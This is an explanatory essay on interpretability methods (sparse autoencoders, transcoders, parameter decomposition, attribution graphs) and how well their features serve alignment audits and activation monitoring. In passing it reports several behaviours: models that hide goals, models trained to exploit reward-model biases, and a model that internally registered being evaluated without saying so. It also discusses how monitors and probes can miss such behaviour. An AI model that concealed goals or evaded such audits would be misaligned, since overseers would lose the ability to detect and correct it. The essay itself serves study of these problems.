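# Whether the same model features can serve interpretability research and safety audits

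## What researchers and auditors each need from a feature

Interpretability research examines the numbers inside neural networks to work out how the networks turn inputs into outputs. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes down the steps a trained network follows to answer a question, so researchers try to recover them. Safety auditors look inside the same networks for a narrower purpose, to find out whether a model has hidden goals, deceives its users, or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Both groups divide a model's internal description of its input into pieces called *features*, and using one set of features for both jobs would save a great deal of effort.

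The question has become more pressing because the same teams now do both interpretability research and safety work. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Auditors are therefore inheriting tools that other people designed for explanation.

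### The basic terms

An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. BERT-base, a language model Google released in 2018, computes 768 numbers per layer for each token (a word or word fragment). Nobody could tell by looking at the numbers for "ran" that the word is a verb.

A *neuron* is a single unit inside a layer, and its output is one number. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) describes a neuron in a language model that responds most strongly to text about the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Many neurons look less tidy. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the standard example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars.

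The usual explanation for neurons that respond to many unrelated things is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of neurons. Each neuron can then take part in many combinations and respond to many features. This is geometrically possible because, although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored this way interfere with each other a little, but the network can tolerate the interference because few of them are present at once. In a toy demonstration, a network compresses five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them, and it preserves more of the five as each one becomes rarer.

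Superposition is no longer a safe assumption. Cammarata, who helped find the early evidence for it, now attributes the messy neurons in one much-studied image network to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, while 2–4% remain unexplained. The figure depends on the threshold for counting weak responses, and Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper also from Goodfire, finds that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly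 unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

If that holds up, neurons could give auditors a *basis* (a set of features for describing activations) that needs no further training. A sequel by the same two researchers, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

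Most current tools rely on directions instead. A direction is a list of weights **v**, one for each number in the activation **a**, and the feature's strength is the sum of the products, **v** · **a**. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its strength, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a concept chosen in advance. To build one for happy tweets, a researcher collects a model's activations **a** on tweets that people have labeled as happy or not, then fits weights **w** and an offset *b* so that σ(**w** · **a** + *b*) is near 1 for the happy tweets and near 0 for the rest. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

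*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction **v** to its activations **a**, giving **a** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) make an "honesty" direction by subtracting a model's layer-40 activations on dishonest responses from those on honest ones, then add this direction at every token.

A *label* is a short description attached to a feature, such as "Arabic text". A *concept* is a property that people can name and agree is present or absent. Features and concepts need to be kept distinct because a feature is a numerical object that exists whether or not any concept matches it.

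### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers who want features without choosing the concepts beforehand usually train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation **x** into a list of unit activations **z**, often longer than **x** itself, and its decoder turns **z** back into an approximation **x̂**. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, give the loss that training tries to minimise as

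$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared difference between the copy and the original, summed over all the numbers in the activation. It rewards accurate reconstruction. The right-hand term is λ times the sum of the absolute unit activations, and it rewards using few units and keeping their activations small. Raising λ sets more activations to zero but makes the copy less accurate.

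A small calculation shows why this penalty switches units off entirely instead of merely turning them down. Take one unit whose decoder direction has length one, ignore the other units, and suppose the activation extends a distance *a* along that direction. If the unit takes the value *z*, its share of the loss is (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*. That expression is smallest at *z* = *a* − λ/2 when *a* is larger than λ/2, and at *z* = 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, a component of 3 produces a unit activation of 2.5 and a component of 0.4 produces nothing. (The surviving units also come out slightly too small, and one popular variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest units.)

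The loss used to train an SAE doesn't reward readability. Suppose one SAE has a unit for Arabic text, and another has a unit for a mixture of Arabic text, tax law and semicolons. If they copy activations equally well with the same total activity, they have the same loss. Researchers hope for readable units because any one sentence contains only a few of the world's many concepts, so a sparse description might divide text the way people do. It often does to a degree, but this hope depends on an assumption about language that training doesn't test. The loss for a *transcoder*, which imitates what a layer does to its input instead of copying an activation, doesn't reward readability either.

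The labels therefore come from a separate step. In the basic method, a language model reads some texts that strongly activate a unit and some that don't, then writes a label describing what the activating texts have in common. A language model then marks which texts contain that concept, and the label's score measures how closely those marks match the unit's actual activity.

### What an alignment audit involves

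In an *alignment audit*, an auditor looks for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model and tries to find its causes. This is harder than an ordinary test because the auditor may not know what to look for and the model's answers may not reveal it. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also read or change its activations.

Most developers' audits happen before release. Their staff question the model, test it on simulated tasks and, increasingly, examine its internals. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, investigators used *natural language autoencoders*, pairs of models in which one describes activations in words and the other reconstructs the activations from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the descriptions pointed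 to cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so.

Auditors investigating an incident know what the model did and need to find out why. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists several such investigations by the company into its own models, including an October 2026 report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Outsiders also do this work, often with less access. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's July 2026 incident from transcripts, without access to the model's internals.

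In continuous monitoring, automated detectors check a model's text or activations while it trains or works, and people review whatever the detectors flag. One reason to monitor activations, according to Lindsey, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to find.

Developers still do much of the safety auditing themselves, or invite outsiders to do it on terms the developers set. Illinois will require independent annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

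Nobody knows how many flaws a real audit missed. An *auditing game* avoids this problem by planting a known flaw. A red team trains a model to have a particular hidden behaviour and not to disclose it. A blue team that hasn't been told about the behaviour or the training investigates with an agreed set of tools, and someone compares its findings with the planted behaviour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises a 2025 game in which the red team trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* automates the procedure with 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, and an AI agent in place of the blue team.

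Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a *model organism*. Evidence from a model organism has a built-in weakness. The red team can observe that the model misbehaves as intended, but it would need the tools being tested to confirm that the flaw looks the same inside the model as one that arose by accident.

### Two sets of requirements

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate two ways of working. One starts from the parts of a network and asks what each part does. The other starts from a concept and looks for the parts that correspond to it. Researchers who want to explain a computation lean towards the former, and what they ask of a feature follows from that:

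- The features should reconstruct the activation. The common measure is *variance explained*, one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared distance of activations from their average. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average.
- Each feature should play the causal role that the explanation gives it. If a feature supposedly makes the model write "Texas", then removing it should make "Texas" less likely, on new prompts as well as on the ones that suggested the idea.
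- The features should leave little out, and a good reconstruction score does not guarantee this. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting a leading SAE of that time into a language model cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The small remainder that the SAE failed to copy evidently mattered a good deal.
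- The features should interact simply. Researchers draw *attribution graphs*, maps of which features influenced which others on the way to an output, and a graph in which everything depends on everything else explains no more than the raw weights do.

A researcher doesn't need a feature to have a name. They can work with feature 20,117 for months and learn exactly what activates it and what it does without ever finding an ordinary word for it. In the discussion under Bushnaq's comment, another participant proposed treating explainability as a separate axis of SAE quality alongside reconstruction, with progress meaning a better tradeoff between the two.

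An auditor has to reach a finding and defend it, so the requirements are different:

- The concept must be one that a person can name, and the feature must be *legible*, meaning that people can read it and apply it correctly. "The model treats this as a test" can go into a report. An unnamed direction that correlates with trouble is harder to act on.
- The error rates must be known. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains sabotage, and a detector catches 90% of those but also fires on 1% of innocent transcripts. Among a million transcripts it will flag 90 real cases and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is genuine.
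- There should be some chance of surfacing the unexpected. Sharkey and colleagues mention an image model that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and nobody would have trained a probe for fingers. Peng and colleagues see the best use of SAEs here, since an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts that no one had to propose.
- The cost must allow for long transcripts. A probe needs one weighted sum per token. *Activation oracles*, models that answer questions about another model's activations, need far more: Sheshadri and colleagues queried theirs five times at every token of 50 prompts, and at that rate an agent's transcript of 200,000 tokens would take a million queries.
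- An outsider must be able to check the evidence. Lindsey lists legible public communication about the causes of misalignment among the growing needs, and a finding that only the developer can reproduce asks the public to take the developer's word for it.

Some of these requirements conflict within one job. A probe takes little compute and its errors are easy to measure on labelled data, but it can find only what its maker thought of. The requirements differ most between the two jobs, because the researcher's aim is to explain what the model does with the information, while an auditor's alarm can work without that explanation.

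### Really in the model, or good enough for a purpose

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) name these two standards in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. *Ontological faithfulness* means that an explanation describes the model's actual structure, while *instrumental adequacy* means only that it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling what the model does. A "deception feature" might be part of the model's own computation, or it might be a convenient summary that lets an auditor predict lies. This report uses *faithful* in the stronger sense, for explanations that match what the model actually computes.

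Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from a layer, and a well-scored SAE label predicts when a unit is active, so both are evidence of association. Steering is an intervention. It shows that pushing in a direction changes the output, but not that the model normally uses that direction. The questions people ask after an incident, such as whether the model would have refused if a feature had been absent, are counterfactual and need the most evidence. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They count these only as potential gaps, because a verb like "encodes" may just be the field's usual wording.

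The pragmatic reply is to judge tools by their performance on well-chosen test problems. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test problem carries over to other problems only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. That seems right for safety work, where the most important cases tend to differ from those available for testing.

An older experiment shows most clearly that a property can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in BERT's activations, then removed the direction the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they passed the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured the percentage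 of words it predicted correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
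| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can read phrase boundaries from BERT with 83–85% accuracy, against about 59% for guessing, yet BERT predicts words slightly better when that information is removed. Joshi and colleagues use part of speech as their example and write that removing it had minimal effect, but the original figures show that it mattered a great deal. The phrase-boundary result does support their general point that a probe can read information the model doesn't need for its predictions.

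Even in this case, BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries. In these runs, it could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, somewhat more than random removal did. They also suggest that BERT may process the boundaries at an earlier layer and no longer use them by the last one.

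The same caution applies to a probe that detects "this is a test" in a model's activations. It may be adequate as an alarm if someone has measured its error rates and the incoming text stays similar to the text it was built on. To support the stronger claim that the model behaved well *because* it recognised a test, an investigator would have to remove that information, run the model again, and compare the result with that of a random removal.

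## How features that explain a model's computation are found and tested

An SAE can reconstruct an activation almost perfectly and still lose the part that later layers use. Suppose an activation consists of two unrelated numbers, one with a variance of 99 and the other with a variance of 1, and later layers use only the low-variance number. A reconstruction that copies the high-variance number exactly and replaces the other with its average explains 99% of the variance but removes everything the later layers use. Copying the low-variance number and averaging the other explains only 1% of the variance but leaves the output unchanged. Real activations are less lopsided, but squared error still measures only the size of a mistake, while its effect on the output depends on how later layers use the activation.

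Even if SAE features reconstructed a model's activations perfectly, they would describe its states but not the steps between them. Sharkey and colleagues point out that these features are inputs and outputs of the model's mechanisms, while the weights and nonlinear functions implement the mechanisms. If a "Texas" feature is active at one layer and an "Austin" feature at a later one, a researcher still doesn't know whether the first feature led to the second.

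*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *behavioural* faithfulness for explanations that produce the same outputs as the model. Researchers also want an explanation's internal steps to match the model's, but matching outputs is much easier to measure and train for.

### Choosing features by their effects

End-to-end training is the most direct response. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) keeps the SAE's structure and changes its target. The rest of the model, with its weights frozen, runs on the SAE's approximation of the activation. The loss is

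$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

where *y* is the model's original set of probabilities for the next token and *ŷ* is the set it produces with the SAE in place. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The other term is the usual penalty on unit activations. What comes out is a dictionary of features that preserve the model's predictions. In the two-number example, this loss would keep the low-variance number and drop the other.

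*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) estimates that training six SAEs end-to-end at a model's middle layer takes up to 48 times as much computation to run the model as ordinary training. End-to-end training runs the model forwards twice and backwards once, which takes four times as much computation as a single forward pass. Ordinary training can also stop at the middle layer, which halves its computation, and reuse the same activations for all six SAEs, which divides it by six. The paper proposes training on squared error as usual and adding the KL term only for a short final stage. This removed 20–50% of the extra prediction loss that the SAE caused, though results on other tests of SAE quality were mixed.

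The *local interaction basis* is a method for finding features that affect the next layer and interact with few others. It uses a model's activations and the Jacobian between neighbouring layers, a table of how much each number in the later layer changes when each number in the earlier one changes. It picks new coordinates that line up with the Jacobian's main directions, orders them by their effect on the next layer, and drops those that don't affect the output. The result is a set of features and a graph of their interactions. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) reports that the method isolated the relevant features in a network that does modular addition and in a small image classifier. On two small language models, the interactions were still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest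 variation. This may be because a change of coordinates can't produce more features than the activation has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition.

### Imitating a layer instead of copying its output

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms each token's activation separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total, the *residual stream*. If **x** is the input to an MLP block and **y** is its output, an SAE trained on the output learns to reconstruct **y** from **y** itself. A transcoder learns to predict **y** from **x**, also using only a few active features, so its features have to capture both what the block does and when it does it.

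The transcoder's task looks harder, because the SAE receives as input the same output it has to reconstruct. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model in which every MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few vectors from a fixed dictionary, so the researchers knew the right features. An SAE of the right size could in principle have represented that dictionary exactly, but the transcoder did better on every metric, at every sparsity level and with every method of enforcing sparsity tested. The researchers attribute this to a "genuine difference between reconstructing a representation and approximating a computation". A plausible explanation is that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the MLP's output **y** fairly well, but far fewer also fit the conditions in its input **x** that activate each vector.

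Evidence from ordinary language models supports the same conclusion. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers replace SAEs on MLP outputs with *skip transcoders*, which add a linear path from input to output alongside the sparse features. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) summarises that work as finding that transcoder features got higher interpretability scores than SAE features on average, and that the linear path fixed the transcoders' sometimes worse reconstruction. However, the features can't explain what the linear path contributes to the output, because that contribution doesn't pass through any of them.

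A *cross-layer transcoder* lets features at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives the standard form. At each layer *l* an encoder turns the input **x**ˡ into sparse feature activations **a**ˡ, and the reconstruction adds up contributions from every layer so far:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, \mathbf{a}^{k}$$

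A result that the model computes in an early layer and uses in later ones can then appear as a single feature, instead of as a near-copy at every layer. The paper's variant, from November 2026, dynamically allocates active features across layers. Such tools are no longer limited to large companies. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 processors.

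Another recent design combines transcoders with end-to-end training. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) first trains transcoders with a high limit on active features, then lowers the limit and fine-tunes them backwards from the output. The transcoder nearest the output is trained to preserve the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence, and each earlier one is trained to predict the sparse features of the layer after it.

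### Splitting the weights

Transcoders replace part of a model with a network of a different shape, while *parameter decomposition* keeps the original network and divides its weights into pieces. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the weights are a natural place to look for a model's mechanisms because training encodes them there.

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used pieces that were each as large as the whole model, so it needed a great deal of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the pieces much smaller, but still worked only with small models, mostly toy ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which extended the approach to a complete but small language model with four layers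 and 67 million parameters.

VPD takes in the trained weights and a large body of text. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\mathbf{W} \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

Each piece of the matrix measures how much of the direction **v** the incoming activation contains and outputs the direction **u** scaled by that amount. There are endless ways to split a matrix into such pieces, and training searches for a split in which only a few pieces matter for any given token.

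To do so, it trains a second network that gives every piece a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. The model then runs with each piece multiplied by *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with *g* = 1 therefore stays at full strength, while the output should stay the same whatever the strength of a piece with *g* = 0. The loss has five terms. Two measure the KL divergence from the original output, one with random values of *r* and the other with values an optimiser picks to make the divergence as large as possible. Another two penalise importance, with an extra penalty for pieces that are often important. The last keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights. The result is a list of pieces and, for each token, an estimate of which ones the model needed.

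The worst-case term prevents a decomposition from scoring well by acting as a lookup table. Such a decomposition would have one piece for each training text, built to give the right output for that text alone, and would mark every other piece as unimportant. It would score perfectly if training always switched the unimportant pieces off completely, even though it would contain no information about how the model works. It fails when arbitrary mixtures of those pieces are left on.

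In the 67-million-parameter model, VPD used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. When the researchers allowed up to eight times as many pieces as in their smallest run, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders given larger dictionaries kept using more features. To test how interpretable the pieces were, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to pick out the one that didn't. It did about equally well with VPD pieces and ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

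The researchers also edited the model by hand. Several pieces of the model responded specifically to the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. The researchers changed the output of one piece so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, but a conventional adjustment trained on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case. The edit is still some evidence that they understood part of the algorithm, because they chose it from their explanation without training on any examples of the desired behaviour.

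VPD's own guarantee is weak. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, and the output was nothing like the original's. The researchers argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, since an optimiser can exploit random noise in unused circuits, but they want VPD to be much more robust than it is.

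### When matching the output misleads

The same experiments exposed a problem with end-to-end training. The researchers trained transcoders to preserve the model's output with all four MLP blocks replaced at once. When the model runs, each transcoder can receive either the activation from the original model or the activation produced by the earlier replacements, including their errors. A transcoder that computed what the MLP block computes would do about equally well either way. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

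| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, and this stopped working when the pattern of errors changed. Transcoders trained one layer at a time held up better, raising the loss by 0.13–0.19 when inserted singly and by 0.56–0.99 when all four were inserted together. End-to-end training therefore keeps the features relevant to the output but can make them less faithful to the model's steps. In these experiments it also made them harder to interpret. The intruder test was harder with end-to-end transcoders than with VPD's pieces, which had roughly matched the ordinary transcoders.

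VPD's inventors ran the comparison themselves, on only one small model. VPD's advantage over transcoders at a given level of sparsity also disappeared once both had the same training objective. Even so, the mismatch is so large that no one should conclude from a good output score alone that a replacement works like the original.

### From Dallas to Austin

Features become an explanation when researchers can say how they act on one another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced how it arrived at "Austin". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the case as a benchmark for what a tested explanation looks like. The procedure for building such an attribution graph goes roughly as follows:

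1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP blocks. The result is a *replacement model*.
2. They run the prompt and record which features are active at each token. They hold the attention patterns at the values the original model gave them, and add an *error term* wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. With these corrections, the replacement gives the original's answer on this prompt.
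3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is a multiplication: the earlier feature's activity times the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. If a "Texas" feature had an activity of 4 and its overlap with an "Austin" feature were 0.5, it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. (These numbers are invented.)
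4. They remove weak links, group features with similar meanings, and read the remaining paths. In this case, a "Texas" feature became active on the way from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The two-step explanation is still only a hypothesis. The model may have memorised that questions about Dallas and capitals end in "Austin", and the Texas feature may be active because Dallas is in Texas, without contributing to the answer. The graph gives a reason to doubt this, but its links come from the replacement model, and a model that had memorised the answer might have a similar replacement model.

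The intervention distinguishes between the two explanations. The researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted a California feature without changing the question. If the model had memorised the answer, it should still have output "Austin", but it output "Sacramento". The features came from the transcoder, but the original model produced the answer, so if the graph had been badly wrong, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared.

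The specific answer a model gives after an intervention also matters. A large change to the model's activations can easily make it answer wrongly, but damage alone would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state that the researchers had inserted. When the predicted effect is less specific, researchers need a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each intervention with one on the same number of randomly chosen features at each layer, drawn from outside the groups with relevant concepts.

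Šekrst and Geld note that the Texas feature still comes from the transcoder, and that other ways of dividing up the activation might respond to the swap in the same way. The experiment supports the claim that the model was using information about the state, but it doesn't establish that the model contains a separate part corresponding to the transcoder's feature.

An attribution graph also leaves out how its parts combine. It records the strength of each influence but not the function that produces it, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out about their own graphs. Some measures of influence are biased too. For example, when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the gradient through it is tiny, so a gradient-based measure understates the effect of removing an earlier feature entirely.

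Their study of bracket-matching shows that a small graph can give the right answer without capturing the whole mechanism. The model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". A graph of just 14 pieces gave the right answer when everything else was left on only at its estimated importance, but failed when an optimiser could choose how much of the supposedly unimportant remainder to leave on. Even for the simpler prediction after "u", the graph that passed this test had 162 pieces. The 14-piece graph is much easier to follow, and the researchers found some of the main pathways in it. Removing two of its pieces from the original model cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.046.

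### What the replacement leaves out

Error terms make the replacement model agree with the original on a given prompt, but they don't explain anything. Sharkey and colleagues describe them as containing "everything else". They also cite evidence that a simple linear formula can predict much of the errors' direction from the original activation. This suggests that the errors aren't random noise and that dictionaries systematically miss some structure.

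Researchers use several scores to measure how much is missing. CLT-Forge reports a variance explained of about 0.7–0.8 for its cross-layer transcoders and a *replacement score* of 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the influence from input to output passes through features rather than error terms. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) checks how often a replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's. The tokens matched 98.7% of the time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the paper takes this to rule out a poor decomposition as the reason for failing to find a particular circuit. That conclusion seems too strong, because agreement on the top token is a behavioural test, and the transcoders that compensated for one another's errors had also done well in the conditions they were trained for.

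Prediction loss gives a less flattering picture. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, at a point five-sixths of the way through the network. They ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and measured how well it predicted text. The usual score at the time compared the damage with that from setting the activation to zero:

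$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

By this measure, the SAE recovered 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream raises a model's loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues instead measured the loss in terms of training compute. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted had the same loss that a language model would reach with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

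The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly late in training. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed had a final loss of 2.71. A rise to 2.72 returned it to its level after 82% of its training, and a rise to 2.84 returned it to its level after 27%. So the 10% estimate means that the reconstruction error cancelled an improvement in prediction that had taken most of the training to achieve, not that the SAE lost 90% of what GPT-4 knew.

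That estimate is from 2024 and concerns one SAE at one layer. Few researchers have reported the measure since. When researchers decomposed a whole model with VPD, they recovered 8–27%, depending on how they treated the unimportant pieces, though they warn that comparing such different models may not be fair. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

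For an auditor, missing a rare behaviour is a bigger worry than the average loss. A behaviour that appears in one transcript in 10,000 adds almost nothing to an average, so a dictionary could miss it completely and still have an excellent score. If the features show no sign of a hidden goal, the auditor also needs a reason to believe that no such goal is in the error term.

Attribution graphs also take a lot of human labour, because each prompt needs its own graph. Šekrst and Geld stress how much effort the Dallas graph took compared with the billions of times people use a production model. Dictionary features add to the work by breaking the computation into many small parts and interactions that someone has to put back together, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) call a "complexity tax" in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe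 Prompting* tries to automate some of the grouping. For now, attribution graphs suit an investigator who wants to know what caused one troubling transcript, but they are poorly suited to searching a million transcripts for trouble.

### The case for complete reverse engineering

Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 study, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, but the overall picture can be badly wrong, whereas a debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. Complete understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming but careful.

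Gao's other argument is that future systems may look very different from current ones, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Researchers who know why it works have a better chance of telling when a new model no longer meets the conditions it depends on. A supporter replying to the essay added that training a model against a warning signal encourages it to hide whatever triggers the signal. On this view, someone who understands what causes the warning can fix that instead, and may be harder to fool in the first place.

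Gao argues that progress can be measured even without an agreed definition of full understanding. One test replaces a feature's real activations with those predicted from its written explanation and checks whether the model still performs well. Another checks whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of these tests. Gao sees this as room for improvement, and points to a 2022 circuit that needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain a simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this by training new models to have sparse connections, so the two results aren't fully comparable, and nobody can yet do the same to a model already in use.

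The main objection in the replies is that the goal may be impossible. Models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Even a complete answer to one specific question has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn it. Settling for good but incomplete arguments is also difficult in practice, because models often *self-repair*. When a researcher removes one part, others compensate, so the removed part seems less important than it was. The critic also asked what makes the programme more ambitious than the pragmatic work it is supposed to improve on, once researchers accept incomplete arguments.

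The critic still wanted people to pursue most of this research, partly because it may transfer better to unfamiliar systems, so in practice the disagreement is largely about how long it will take. Gao hopes for an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, as a step towards GPT-2. The supporter who worried about hidden signals thought promising work in this area might mean work that "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Without that help soon, auditors will work with partial explanations for many more generations of models.

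## Where the units of computation and human concepts part

A hypothetical network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as neck length, body size and furriness. Its last thirty layers turn those numbers into a picture. Nothing in the drawing layers is specific to giraffes. If someone set the fifty numbers by hand to describe a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none.

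This thought experiment comes from an online discussion among interpretability researchers. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on activations in the drawing layers, using requests for a thousand animals. Two dictionaries could reconstruct these activations perfectly. One has a unit for each of the fifty numbers, and all fifty are active for every drawing. The other has a unit for each of the thousand animals, and only one is active at a time.

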